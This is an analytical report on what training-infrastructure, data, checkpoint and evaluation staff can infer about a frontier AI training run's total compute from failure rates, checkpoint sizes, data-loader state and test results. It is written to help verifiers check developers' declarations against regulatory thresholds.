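Some on-call engineers deal only with hardware and have no reason to open the training log, but they know how often something breaks. Larger jobs fail more often, so these engineers might try to estimate a job's size from the number of alerts.

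The best-known record is from Llama 3 405B, which had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on up to 16,384 GPUs, about one every three hours. (Meta's count of 466 includes 47 expected ones.) Salpekar and colleagues give rates for two larger jobs. The first, which Meta ran repeatedly on about 32,000 GPUs, had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day. For the second, at about 100,000 GPUs, they give one failure every 18 minutes. The table converts all three rates to the same unit, assuming eight GPUs per server, and shows what an engineer who received 20 alerts a day would conclude from each.

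| Job | Interruptions a day | Interruptions per 1,000 servers a day | Job size implied by 20 alerts a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 405B, 16,384 GPUs | 7.8 | 3.8 | 42,000 GPUs |
| Later Meta job, about 32,000 GPUs | 9.2 | 2.3 | 70,000 GPUs |
| Meta at about 100,000 GPUs | 80 | 6.4 | 25,000 GPUs |

The largest answer is nearly three times the smallest, although all three rates come from the same company and at least the two larger jobs were run by an operation with years of practice. An engineer who moved from the Llama job to the 32,000-GPU job would have seen only about a fifth more interruptions on twice as many chips. The last row is the least certain because the paper describes the 18 minutes as an estimate in one place and production data in another.

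Engineers can't reliably judge a job's size from its alerts, because failure rates change as engineers learn to prevent failures and are far higher on new hardware. Faulty GPU computation used to be the most common cause of interruptions at Meta, but it fell to fourth place after engineers began removing misbehaving GPUs more aggressively. *SIGMA* (2025), by a Microsoft Research team, reports that a cluster with more than 1,600 newly introduced AI chips had 5.52 disruptions a day at first, about 12 times the per-chip rate of Meta's 32,000-GPU job. Large jobs on those chips typically ran for 2.67 hours before a failure, but within a few months the team had kept a 2,048-chip job running for more than 79 hours without a break.

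The kind of model also affects how often incidents occur. Wan and colleagues describe two production runs on the same 9,600-GPU cluster. One trained a conventional model for three months and had 175 incidents, about 58 a month, while the other trained a mixture-of-experts model for one month and had 125. ByteDance's engineers attribute part of the difference to the custom code that mixture-of-experts training needs, which leads to more restarts and reversed changes.

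Alerts from a whole platform give even less information about any one run. Over three months, ByteDance's platform handled 778,135 language-model training jobs and recorded about 55,000 incidents, or one for every 14 jobs. General GPU software errors made up 36% of the incidents, restarts to change code or data 17%, and jobs that hung without an error message 10%. Most of the jobs must have been small, so someone who received every alert could infer little about the largest run from the number of alerts.

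Failure statistics can show how long a run lasted if the reader also knows the size of the cluster. Meta's table of causes for the 32,000-GPU job lists 678 interruptions. At 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day, a job of that size has about 9.2 a day, so the table covers about 74 days of training. At an MFU of 40% in BF16, that comes to 8 × 10^25 FLOP. The table may cover more than one run, since the job was a recurring one, but an engineer who kept such a table for a single run could use its hardware faults to estimate its total compute in the same way.

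ByteDance's paper reveals a similar amount. Across the usual range of MFU, 9,600 GPUs working for three months in BF16 would do between 1.5 × 10^25 and 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP, though the paper doesn't state the absolute MFU or the exact size of either model. If the run used BF16, its total was above the European threshold.

### What on-call engineers write down

A logbook from Meta shows what ends up in on-call notes. Meta trained OPT-175B, a language model with 175 billion parameters, on about 1,000 A100 GPUs at the end of 2021 and released its daily notes with the model. Meta AI's *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* describes the notes as a way to disclose both the computing used and the human effort needed when the machines or the training became unstable. The run is tiny by current standards, but developers seldom publish such detailed notes.

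*Infrastructure and platforms for training*, a set of course notes, quotes several entries from the 114-page logbook. They include a "Node failure at ~1950 steps", a note that the team needed to swap out machine 68, and a warning that idle machines cost $2,500 an hour. The cluster had 992 GPUs, so that was $2.52 per GPU-hour. An engineer who knew roughly what Meta paid for a GPU-hour could therefore have worked out the size of the cluster from the warning.

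The logbook also shows how calendar time can mislead. According to the reference page *OPT-175B*, the run took 4.3 × 10^23 FLOP and each GPU averaged 147 trillion operations per second. At that speed, 992 GPUs would have needed 34 days, but the training lasted 63 calendar days, from 5 November 2021 to 6 January 2022. Multiplying the speed by all 63 days would give 7.9 × 10^23 FLOP, about 85% too much. The logbook's entries on failures and restarts contain the information needed to correct this error.

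Notes like these may be better evidence for a verifier than someone's memory. Engineers wrote them during the run for the next person on duty, and a false step number could have made that person restart the job from the wrong place. A developer with something to hide could forbid written notes, but it would lose the reasons behind each change, since a chart of the learning rate shows only that someone lowered it and when.

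### Which alerts still need people

The OPT team restarted its run by hand at least 35 times because of hardware failures and estimated that software had restarted it more than 70 times, so people handled roughly a third of the restarts. According to a talk on sam.onl (2026), automation handled 99% of failures for Llama 3, which would leave about 4 of the 419 failures for people.

Hardware causes most interruptions. The survey *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024) puts its share at 78% for Llama 3, and the share was also 78% in Meta's 32,000-GPU job. Many of these faults have a clear signal and an obvious remedy. When a GPU disappears or a disk fails, software can replace the server with a spare and restart the job. In ByteDance's three-month run, this method resolved 128 of the 175 incidents. The system resolved another 15, all hangs or slowdowns,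 by removing a whole group of suspect machines, and 12 more by reversing recent code changes. The other 20 were restarts that engineers requested to change code or data.

Networks also increasingly recover from failures automatically. OpenAI's *Supercomputer networking to accelerate large scale AI training* (2026) introduces a protocol for large training clusters, developed with AMD, Broadcom, Intel, Microsoft and NVIDIA. The protocol sends each transfer over hundreds of paths at once. The Decoder's *OpenAI built a networking protocol with AMD, Broadcom, Intel, Microsoft, and NVIDIA* explains that it can also detect a failed link or switch and reroute the data. A technician can then replace the part without stopping the run.

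Hangs are harder to diagnose because every chip stops at nearly the same moment, and often none of them produces an error. Meta's diagnostic tool collects data from all GPUs every 5 to 20 seconds and works out which chip the others are waiting for. When engineers deliberately caused about 1,500 failures in jobs with hundreds of GPUs each, the tool identified the right server in 97.8% of cases. *Mycroft* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports more modest results for a system used in production at ByteDance. That system detected communication problems within 15 seconds in 90% of cases but found the cause within 20 seconds in only 60%.

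People are still needed most when a chip returns wrong numbers without reporting an error. Meta's 32,000-GPU job had 37 interruptions from numerical problems. Engineers traced all of them to seven servers, in investigations that took several hours to several days. In one case, they found that 32 neighbouring parameters in a model of 2 trillion had jumped by more than 10 million. They looked up which server held that part of the model, tested it and confirmed the fault.

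An engineer needs a map of the model's parts and the servers that hold them to do this, so engineers in this role can't avoid knowing the model's size. The 2 trillion parameters are the total, and the parameter formula uses only the active ones. But the faulty parameters were in one expert, or subnetwork, of one layer, and an engineer who can find a particular expert can probably also find out how many experts each token uses.

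Mistakes in the design of a model take even longer to find. *SIGMA* lists three failures of this general kind, one from a software bug and two from badly chosen settings, which took 4, 11 and 14 days to diagnose. The last also wasted 15 days of training. In another run, the loss looked normal for about 25,000 steps before the problem became visible. Anyone investigating such a failure has to study the loss curve and the settings together, and sees the step number on every chart.

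*L4* (2025), a study of failed training jobs, found that engineers had to go through the logs by hand in 89.9% of cases, which suggests much less automation than the Llama figure does. The two results probably measure different things, because software can restart a job by removing every machine that might be at fault, and people can look for the cause later. In one of ByteDance's cases, the system removed six machines and training went on, but engineers needed several days of tests to establish that two of the six had defective chips.

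Retrying doesn't always work either. On Lablup's cluster, only 4 of 12 series of automatic restarts got the job running again. Manual recovery did worse, succeeding 12.5% of the time, though the samples are small. If a job needs 60 servers and only 59 work, automatic restarts will keep failing until someone finds another server.

Automation therefore first replaces the people who swapped servers, who needed to know little about the run. The staff who remain are mostly runtime engineers and specialists in numerical faults, who know much more, though AI agents may take over some of their work too.

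### What each role can work out

The table compares the operating roles. Job titles differ between companies, and in a small company one person may do several of these jobs.

| Role | Figures the job shows | Can the person work out the total? | Could they work without the figures? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runtime engineer for the largest runs | Chip count, step number, time per step, often speed per chip | Yes, usually within a factor of 2 | Not without the chip count |
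| On-call engineer for the training job | The same, plus the loss and sometimes the MFU | Yes, and without guessing if the MFU is on the dashboard | For hardware faults, mostly yes; for slow or unstable training, only with difficulty |
| Specialist in numerical faults | Model size and structure, step number, the servers involved | Yes, with either the batch size or the chip count | No |
| Engineer repairing one replica | Chips in that replica, step number, time per step | Only with the number of replicas | Yes |
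| Network engineer | Machines, links and traffic | An upper limit, if they know how long the run lasted | They need the cluster's size but not the run's |
| Data-centre technician or power engineer | Machines, power and temperature, often in one building | Rarely | Yes |
| Cloud provider's capacity or billing staff | Chips reserved, hours and basic usage data | Yes, usually within a factor of 2 if the reservation covers one run | No, because the provider has to assign the chips and charge for them |

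Runtime engineers can't avoid knowing the chip count because some faults appear only at full scale. Lablup and its partners saw no major problem when they tested their cluster with two to four servers. With 60 servers, the run took more than eight hours to start, until they changed how it read its data. Meta's engineers couldn't wait for their cluster to be ready, so they simulated a 100,000-GPU job on ordinary processors, which required knowing the job's intended size in advance. They found that one routine check, in which the parts of the job agree on which of them are healthy, took 9 seconds at that scale, and they cut it to 0.7 seconds.

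OpenAI's job advertisement for a *Training, Process Management Engineer* describes software that launches and supervises everything from a researcher's experiments to runs on "100's of thousands and even millions of machines and accelerators." An engineer could improve parts of that software without seeing any particular run. The duties also include monitoring jobs on the company's largest supercomputers and debugging across large clusters. People doing that work would see how many machines a run uses, but they wouldn't need to know its token budget.

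On-call engineers who handle only hardware could manage with less information. They can replace a faulty server if an alert identifies it, and "20% slower than yesterday" can stand in for the time per step. Lablup's infrastructure team did without measurements of each step's speed, so operators noticed slow servers only when they compared one session with another. Until a slow server is found, it delays the whole job.

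### When someone sees only part of the job

Meta's method for 100,000 GPUs divides the job into replicas, self-contained groups of chips that each hold the whole model and train it on part of the data. The replicas exchange results at every step. The full-scale test used 12 replicas of 8,192 GPUs. When a chip fails, only its own replica has to restart. Ranks are numbered from zero within each replica, so an engineer who repaired a single replica would never see a rank above 8,191.

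If that engineer mistook the replica for the whole job, they would estimate the example above at 2.8 × 10^25 FLOP instead of 3.3 × 10^26. That estimate is 12 times too low, and it is below the Californian threshold when the true figure is above it. The engineer would still have the right step number and duration, because all the replicas have the same step count.

This conceals the run's scale only if the number of replicas stays secret. The software uses that number, since each replica has to track which others are healthy, and Salpekar and colleagues recommend lowering the learning rate when some are missing. A repairer doesn't need it, but somebody who knew that Meta's engineers had settled on 10 to 20 replicas could multiply by the 8,192 GPUs in each and get 82,000 to 164,000 GPUs, which is within a factor of 2 of the actual number.

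A large job can also span several buildings. If the replicas in Meta's test were evenly divided, each of the four buildings would have held about 24,600 GPUs, so a technician who knew one building well would have seen a quarter of the run. The engineers who designed the network between the buildings had to know that it would carry one job across all of them. *MRC & MSCCL++*, a set of slides on OpenAI's network protocol, gives the use of more than 100,000 GPUs in a single synchronous job as a reason for developing the protocol. Engineers at the partner companies can therefore know what scale OpenAI is preparing for, but not how long any run lasts or how many of the chips it uses.

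Data-centre staff may notice a run before anyone tells them about it. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) reports that the server room warmed by about 5°C while a team trained models with 7 billion parameters, and that chips overheated until the team improved the cooling. Those models were small, so heat like this indicates a demanding job but not necessarily a large one. Power is a better measure of size. The 98,000 H100s in Meta's test could have drawn up to 69 megawatts, not counting the rest of the equipment. Meta also used software that smooths out sudden changes in power draw, which would make it harder to tell from a meter when the job stopped and started.

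### What cloud providers can infer

Many developers rent their chips from companies that keep their own records. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) argue in *Governing Through the Cloud* that these companies could probably tell whether a customer's job is large-scale training and how much computing it has used. They already have most of the information, because they need billing records and basic data on how customers use the hardware. They could do this without reading the customer's code, though they would need access to code and data to check what text a model was trained on or whether the developer had run a particular safety test.

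The provider's staff can still misjudge the total. They see how long a customer reserved the chips, but for OPT-175B the time between the first and last day was nearly twice the time spent training. A reservation may also cover many jobs, in which case it gives only an upper limit for any one of them. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* describes two Meta clusters, with 16,000 and 8,000 GPUs, that ran jobs of widely varying sizes over the eleven months studied.

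Providers can in turn hide some things from their customers. *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (2023) describes training its largest model on 4,096 rented A100 GPUs, with a new, anonymous selection of servers each time the run restarted. The engineers still knew the total number of GPUs, but they couldn't keep a list of unreliable machines, so they had to test all of them at every start.

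Heim and colleagues acknowledge that some of the largest developers own their data centres or have an exclusive partner. Staff there also keep records of chips and hours, because someone has to assign the machines, but those staff may work for the developer whose declaration the verifier is checking.

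## Saving the model and supplying its data: checkpoint, storage and data teams

An on-call engineer can restart a failed run only if the training software has saved its state. Checkpoint engineers write that software, and storage engineers run the file systems that hold the saved copies and the training data. Data teams collect and clean the text, decide how much of each source the model will see, and operate the data loader, the program that feeds text to the chips. The files these teams work with contain both inputs to the parameter formula, the size of the model and the amount of text it has processed. But the file sizes are easy to misread, and the resulting error in the estimate is sometimes large enough to put it on the wrong side of a legal threshold.

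### What a checkpoint contains

The weights, which are the values of the model's parameters, aren't enough to resume training. The optimiser, the part of the program that updates the weights, also keeps running averages for each parameter, and the data loader has to continue from the place where it stopped reading. Wan, Han and colleagues (2024), in *ByteCheckpoint*, list what ByteDance saves for its large models:

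- the weights
- the optimiser state, which is a more precise copy of each weight and two running averages, one of its recent corrections and one of their squares
- the step number, the learning-rate schedule and the state of the random-number generator
- the data loader's state, which includes the location of each source dataset, its share of the training text and the point the loader has reached in it

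A full checkpoint has about 14 bytes per parameter, because each weight typically takes 2 bytes and the precise copy and the two averages take 4 bytes each. *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* gives a matching example, a 980-gigabyte checkpoint for a model with 70 billion parameters. For a text model, the other items are tiny by comparison. Adding chips doesn't make the checkpoint larger, because groups of chips that hold identical copies of the model need to save only one copy. The size therefore depends almost entirely on the number of parameters, as VAST Data's *A Checkpoint on Checkpoints in LLMs* points out.

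For Llama 3.1 405B, the two common kinds of checkpoint come to:

405 billion × 14 bytes = 5.67 terabytes (full training state)

405 billion × 2 bytes = 0.81 terabytes (weights only)

Llama's correct training total, 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, lies between the European and Californian thresholds. Someone who assumes that the 5.67 terabytes of files hold only weights will infer 2.8 trillion parameters and, with Llama's 15.6 trillion tokens, 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP, which is above the Californian threshold. Someone who mistakes the 0.81 terabytes of weights for a full training state will infer 58 billion parameters and 5.4 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the European threshold.

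An engineer who can see the file names is unlikely to make this mistake. ByteDance's software writes the weights and the optimiser state to separate files, so the engineer can add up the sizes of the weight files in bytes and divide by 2 to get the parameter count. This method also works on the 8-billion-parameter test model from MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes a storage benchmark. The model's checkpoint is 105 gigabytes. Optimiser state takes up 90 of these, and the remaining 15 come to about 2 bytes per parameter.

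### How well an outsider can estimate the model's size

A storage supplier has already estimated model sizes from real customers' checkpoints. In *Optimizing Checkpoint Bandwidth for LLM Training* (2025), Lockwood, who works for VAST Data, studied more than 85,000 checkpoints that AI cloud companies had saved on VAST's systems. He couldn't observe the training on the GPU machines, so he grouped checkpoints of similar size into 40 runs, each on more than 1,024 GPUs, and divided the sizes by 14 bytes per parameter. The estimates ranged from 45 billion to more than 1 trillion parameters.

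Lockwood puts the error at about 15% either way, but that depends on every customer saving the full state in roughly the same format. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a run that kept the two running averages in 2 bytes each instead of 4. If DeepSeek saved those averages and the 4-byte weights, the checkpoint had 8 bytes per parameter, and dividing its size by 14 would give a parameter count 43% too low. On a personal website, Lockwood uses 16 bytes per parameter as the rule of thumb. The table shows how much the format matters for a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B.

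| What the files contain | Bytes per parameter | Size for 405 billion parameters | Parameters inferred at 14 bytes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights only | 2 | 0.81 TB | 58 billion |
| 4-byte weights and 2-byte averages, as for DeepSeek-V3 | 8 | 3.24 TB | 231 billion |
| MLCommons benchmark checkpoint | 13 | 5.29 TB | 378 billion |
| Usual full training state | 14 | 5.67 TB | 405 billion |
| Lockwood's other rule of thumb | 16 | 6.48 TB | 463 billion |

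Apart from the first row, all the errors are within a factor of 2, so an outsider who knows that the files hold a full training state can estimate the total number of parameters fairly well. For a mixture-of-experts model, though, the parameter formula needs the number of active parameters.

### DeepSeek-V3, where the file size misleads

DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, but each token uses only 37 billion of them. The chips have to store all the experts, so the checkpoint contains all 671 billion. DeepSeek trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives:

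6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion = 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP (correct)

6 × 671 billion × 14.8 trillion = 6.0 × 10^25 FLOP (wrong)

The wrong figure is 18 times too high and puts the run well above the European threshold, when the run actually reached only a third of that threshold. At 8 bytes per parameter, the checkpoint would have taken 5.4 terabytes, nearly as much as the 5.67 terabytes for Llama 3.1 405B. A storage engineer who compared the two checkpoints would think the runs were similar in scale, but Llama's used more than 11 times as much computing.

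A verifier could catch this error with the hardware figures. DeepSeek reports 2.664 million GPU-hours of pretraining on H800 chips, an export version of the H100 with the same peak speed. Doing 6.0 × 10^25 FLOP in that time would require each chip to perform 6,200 trillion operations per second, more than three times its peak even in the fast 8-bit format.

Someone who can open the checkpoint can estimate the number of active parameters much more accurately than someone who sees only the checkpoint's size. In ByteDance's format, an index file lists every block of parameters by name, with enough information to reconstruct its shape. For DeepSeek-V3, such a list would show 58 layers with 256 selectable experts each. Each expert has about 44 million parameters, so all the experts together have 654 billion. The other 17 billion parameters process every token. The list wouldn't show how many experts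 a token uses, which is 8 per layer, but any guess from 1 to 16 gives between 20 and 58 billion active parameters, which is within a factor of 2 of the true number.

### How the software writes and reloads checkpoints

Saving several terabytes takes time, and the chips would be idle if they had to wait. Developers therefore often make a quick copy close to the chips and move it to shared storage while training continues. Wan, Liu and colleagues describe a ByteDance system that saves at every step. It sends each chip's part of the state to another machine when the network is idle, and keeps copies in ordinary memory and on local disks. It chooses a second machine that it would not remove together with the first after a fault. In tests on up to 16,384 GPUs, saving at every step slowed training by less than 0.9%.

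Staff who run the shared storage would not see these local copies. They see the less frequent ones that developers keep for evaluation, major restarts and records. According to Salpekar and colleagues, one replica in Meta's run on 98,000 GPUs wrote the model and optimiser state to shared storage every 100 steps, which is about every 33 minutes. *Teaching The Old Dog New Tricks* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports intervals of 200 to 500 steps for five large ByteDance runs. In Lockwood's study, an 800-billion-parameter run saved a checkpoint every 40 minutes, and each took 3.6 minutes to write.

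The interval between checkpoints is a poor guide to how many chips a run uses. MLCommons suggests saving about 20 times between expected failures, which means every 9.3 minutes with 16,000 chips and every 1.5 minutes with 100,000. Applying this rule to Meta's 33-minute interval would give about 4,500 GPUs, roughly 1/22 of the actual number. The interval is more useful for working out how long the run is. If checkpoints come every 100 steps and there are 4,320 of them, the run took 432,000 steps.

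When a run restarts with a different number of chips, the software has to redivide the saved state among them. Evaluation also requires this, because it uses far fewer chips than training. Over six months, Wan, Han and colleagues counted 1,870 such conversions to resume pretraining, 13,080 to move to another stage of training and 19,844 for evaluation.

Like runtime engineers, checkpoint engineers for the largest runs have to know the chip count to find faults that appear only at full scale. At ByteDance, planning how to save a 405-billion-parameter model from 8,960 GPUs took 62 seconds, so engineers reused the plan for later saves. The communication library sometimes stopped responding or used up the GPUs' memory. Engineers replaced the library for saving checkpoints, but with tens of thousands of GPUs, the machine coordinating the save became overloaded, and they had to spread its work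 over a hierarchy of machines.

The monitoring tools give these engineers more than the chip count. For each operation, ByteDance's tools record how much data a chip wrote, the chip's rank, the file path and the current step. An engineer can calculate the average time per step from the times of two saves, then estimate the total the same way an on-call engineer does.

### What a storage engineer has to provide

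Storage engineers have to provide enough bandwidth for the busiest moments and enough capacity for all the files, and set rules for how long to keep them. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes a 240-petabyte storage system with 7,500 servers. It could sustain 2 terabytes per second and peak at 7, and checkpoints saturated it for short periods. At the sustained rate, a 5.67-terabyte checkpoint would take about 3 seconds to write.

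The storage capacity alone would have been a poor guide to the size of the run. If Meta had saved a full checkpoint every 100 steps and kept them all, the 1.15 million steps would have produced 65 petabytes, just over a quarter of the capacity. The size of a single GPU's file would have been misleading too. Each GPU saved between 1 megabyte and 4 gigabytes, so an engineer who multiplied one of the largest files by the 16,384 GPUs would have got 66 terabytes, more than 11 times the full training state.

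Lockwood offers a simple way to calculate the necessary bandwidth:

**bandwidth = parameters × 14 bytes ÷ (time between checkpoints × share of that time spent writing)**

Saving a checkpoint of a 405-billion-parameter model every 15 minutes, with 10% of the time spent writing, requires a write speed of 63 gigabytes per second. Somebody has to know the model's size to calculate this, but a lead could give the storage engineer only the required speed, a capacity of 65 petabytes and a deadline, and the engineer could build the right system.

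Keeping old checkpoints doesn't require knowing the step number either. ByteDance keeps all checkpoints so it can trace problems later, and moves older ones from fast drives to cheaper hard disks based on their last-modified date. Its storage team mainly monitors the number of requests, the overall read and write speed, and the remaining space.

The logs contain much more than this work requires. Chen and colleagues collected the path, size and time of every read and write. In one large text run, each server wrote an average of 7.03 gigabytes per checkpoint, and the whole checkpoint was 5 to 10 terabytes. Dividing the total by the average per server gives roughly 700 to 1,400 servers, or 5,700 to 11,400 GPUs if each server had eight. An engineer with logs from the whole run could also see when it started and ended, which would be enough for a rough hardware count, though waiting time would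 inflate it and the engineer would still need to know the chip model.

Some newer methods give storage staff a reason to know more. Chen and colleagues' system copies checkpoints to distant evaluation clusters before anyone requests them, which requires knowing the evaluation schedule. It also duplicates files that thousands of chips will read at start-up, and uses processors in the storage servers to decode images and video for upcoming training steps. Together these changes cut waste from 16,800 to 4,000 GPU-hours per evaluation. A developer that kept its storage and training teams apart might have to give up some of this reduction.

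### Who sees the token budget

The training lead normally sets the token budget, and the data teams have to find suitable text for it. Most of the work is on individual sources. One group might extract text from web pages while another removes duplicates from a collection of code. Both groups need to know what counts as good data and how much they have, but not how much the whole run will use.

File sizes give these teams only a loose idea of the token budget. The large text run that Chen and colleagues studied had a dataset of about 20 terabytes, while a multimodal run used about 6 petabytes, 300 times as much. The second dataset included images and video, so the difference in size is almost no guide to the difference in tokens. Even for text, the token count depends on the tokenizer. On a sample of English, Llama 2's tokenizer averaged 3.17 characters per token and Llama 3's averaged 3.94,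 so 20 terabytes of plain English would be about 6.3 trillion tokens with the first and 5.1 trillion with the second. The files may also be compressed, and the run may use some of them several times or not at all.

The person who sets the mixture, the share of training text that comes from each source, needs the overall budget. For a source whose share stays constant, the figures are related as follows:

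**token budget = tokens in the source × number of passes through it ÷ its share of the mixture**

Suppose a collection of mathematical text has 500 billion tokens, makes up 10% of the training mixture, and the model will go through it three times. The total budget must then be 15 trillion tokens. Anyone who knows those three figures for a single source can calculate this. To hide the budget from the people who prepare the source, a developer has to withhold either the share or the number of passes, neither of which they need to do their job.

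The lead for the data mixture cannot avoid knowing the total scale of the run. If the token budget doubles and the shares stay the same, a model that would have gone through the mathematical text three times will go through it six times, and the lead has to decide whether to accept the repetition or look for more text. Researchers who compare mixtures on small models, as Meta's did for Llama 3, don't have to make that decision, so they can work without knowing the final budget, as scaling-law researchers can.

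Each data source's share of the mixture can also change during a run. Wan, Liu and colleagues write that developers typically start with broad text, then add more science, code and mathematics, and later move to longer documents. Someone who knows the mixture for only one stage can calculate that stage's tokens but may miss most of the run's tokens.

### Why the data loader reveals the token count

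The data loader draws on all the sources, so its state shows how much text the whole run has used. Meta's system for about 100,000 GPUs writes every GPU's data position to a single file at every step. The company's researchers had required that the run neither skip text nor train on the same batch twice, and the file lets a failed replica resume exactly where it stopped. If something goes wrong, an engineer checking whether the run followed this rule has to look at those positions.

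Multiplying the step number by the final batch size also estimates the token count, more closely for DeepSeek-V3 than for Llama 3.1 405B. A full DeepSeek-V3 batch had 63 million tokens, so the roughly 240,000 steps of the main pretraining would give about 15.1 trillion tokens. That is 2% too many, a small error because the batches were below full size only during the first 469 billion tokens.

The number of loader positions can be far lower than the number of chips. When ByteDance trained a 405-billion-parameter model on 8,960 GPUs, it divided the data 70 ways, and 128 GPUs worked together on each part. In that system, only one GPU in each group saves the loader's state, so an engineer who took each saved state for one chip would get a total 128 times too low.

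Data-loader engineers still need the active parameter count or the hardware figures to get from tokens to total FLOP. They often come across some of these figures because the loader has to keep up with the chips. In Chen and colleagues' five runs, preparing the data for a step took 5 to 9 seconds, and a step took 8 to 19 seconds. An engineer who investigates a delay therefore has to watch the time per step and may have to look at the whole job.

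The table applies the test of unavoidable knowledge to these roles.

| Role | Figures the job shows | Can the person work out the total? | Could they work without the figures? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint engineer for the largest runs | Total parameters, chip count, step number, often the shape of the model | Yes, usually within a factor of 2 | No, because some faults appear only at full scale |
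| Storage engineer | File sizes, write times, used capacity | Not from sizes alone; roughly with complete logs and the chip model | Yes, with targets for bandwidth, capacity and retention |
| Person preparing one data source | Size and quality of that source | No | Yes |
| Researcher testing mixtures on small models | Shares and small-run results | No | Yes |
| Mixture lead | Token budget, shares, number of passes | Only with the active parameters | Not without the token budget |
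| Data-loader engineer during the run | Tokens used, batch size, step number, time per step | Yes, with the active parameters | Not while tracing faults; they could write and test the software without them |

A developer could keep the total from a mixture lead by withholding the parameter count, which the lead doesn't need. It is harder to keep the total from anyone who can open the run's last full checkpoint. They can estimate the active parameters to within about a factor of 2 from the shapes of the parameter blocks, and work out the token count from the loader's state or the step number. A copy that contains only weights, which is enough for using the finished model, doesn't include the loader's state or the step number. Access to full checkpoints may therefore matter more than job title.

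## Testing the model and declaring its compute: evaluation and compliance staff

Anyone who can open a run's last full checkpoint can work out the total, and evaluators open checkpoints often. ByteDance's software converted checkpoints for evaluation more than ten times as often as for resuming pretraining. But a list of roles would be wrong to give evaluation staff a single entry, because their jobs differ so much. Some follow the run in progress, while others test the finished model for dangerous abilities, either inside the company or for an outside organisation. Compliance staff, who deal with regulators, may never work with the model, but European law can require them to record the total.

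### Evaluators who follow the run

An evaluator who follows a run gives the same tests to successive checkpoints and plots the scores against the number of steps or tokens. Scores that stop rising can be the first sign of a fault. To run the tests, somebody has to load the model onto chips, which shows how many parameters it has, and the program that runs it needs the number of experts each token uses. The evaluator therefore knows the exact number of active parameters, which a storage engineer has to estimate. If the chart counts tokens, the evaluator can calculate the total pretraining compute from that number and the last point on the chart. If it counts steps, the evaluator also needs the batch size.

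A developer could hide the token count from evaluators by giving them copies of the model that contain only the weights and are labelled 1 to 40. Evaluators would still see whether the scores were rising and, as with the loss, someone who knew the planned length of the run could draw the expected curve on the chart for them. Most evaluators probably know the total or could work it out, but the company could withhold it. The drawback is that an evaluator who saw an odd score would have to ask someone else how far the run had got.

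### People who test the finished model

Testers of dangerous abilities try to find out whether a model could, for example, help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. They need the model, time and suitable tools. Kodama and Chen summarise what the EU's Code of Practice, a set of commitments that developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, expects evaluators to have:

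- access to the model, possibly including its activations, its reasoning text, the scores it gives to each possible next token, and a version with few safeguards
- documents, which may include the system prompt, the training data and earlier test results
- enough time before release, with at least 20 business days recommended
- enough computing, staff and engineering help

Training compute isn't on the list. A developer may mention it in the documents anyway, but the tests don't depend on it, since they check only whether the model can carry out the attack. OpenAI published GPT-4's test results without its compute or its size. Of the items on the list, the training data comes closest to revealing the total. An evaluator might search it for the test questions, but that doesn't require knowing how many tokens the run used.

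Activations reveal more than a manager might expect. At each layer, the model represents a token as a list of numbers, and the length of that list is the model's width. For a model without experts, a common rule of thumb is:

**parameters ≈ 12 × layers × width²**

Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers and a width of 16,384, so the rule gives 406 billion parameters. An evaluator with this kind of access can therefore work out the size of such a model. The rule fails for mixture-of-experts models, and even an evaluator who knew the right size would have to guess the number of training tokens. For recent models, that guess can make the compute estimate hundreds of times too low.

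The Code also expects developers to bring in independent outside evaluators for each new frontier model, unless the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" compared with an earlier one, and to give them adequate access too. Insiders and outsiders may run the same tests, but insiders can also hear about the training run from colleagues or read an internal planning document. An outsider who reaches the model only through an online interface can't see the weights or internal files, and knows only what the developer chooses to share about the training.

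### Why a strong model doesn't imply a large run

Testers know better than almost anyone what a model can do, and they might be able to infer the scale of the run from that. Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators could use scaling laws in reverse, estimating a model's loss from its test scores, then its pretraining compute from that loss. Regulators would then investigate any model that did unusually well for its declared compute. The advantage of this method is that nobody has to disclose the model's design or data.

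Two OpenAI models from 2025 show how far wrong such an inference can go. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 was very likely the smaller run, though the exact totals are uncertain. GPT-5 still outperformed GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks, such as coding, because OpenAI had put its effort into post-training. Until about September 2024, most language models used roughly 100 times as much compute in pretraining as in post-training. New methods for training models to reason then allowed the same performance with about a tenth of the pretraining.

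In a hypothetical example from Epoch AI, a developer would once have spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training. With the new methods, the same $2 million of post-training gives equal performance after only $20 million of pretraining, so the total cost falls from $202 million to $22 million. A tester who ranked the two runs by the models' abilities would call them equal, even though one used about nine times as much computing as the other.

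The budget would have been misleading as well. OpenAI's spending on computing for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, so GPT-5 probably took more computing to develop than GPT-4.5 once the experiments are included. Someone who knew that the budget had grown and the model had improved might have wrongly expected a larger training run.

Single tests are especially unreliable. Erben and colleagues describe GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems on which models once needed about 34 billion parameters to reach 80%. Researchers raised the score of a model with 1.3 billion parameters from 45% to 68% with only about 2% more compute. They also got 63% from a model with 125 million parameters. Such small models seem less flexible across subjects than larger ones, so a broad set of tests would be more reliable.

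Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on a larger one's outputs, makes the problem worse. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the developer doesn't have to count the compute used to train the larger model. The small model can therefore be very capable, and its correctly declared total can look much too low for its abilities. High scores might justify asking for more information, but a tester who knows only the scores can't show that a declared figure is wrong.

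### When more compute triggers new tests

Some testers do get information about compute, because developers have tied tests to it in their safety frameworks, which set out the tests and safeguards they commit to. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy (2023) required new tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework (2023) set the interval at a twofold increase, and Google DeepMind aimed for a sixfold interval in its first Frontier Safety Framework (2024).

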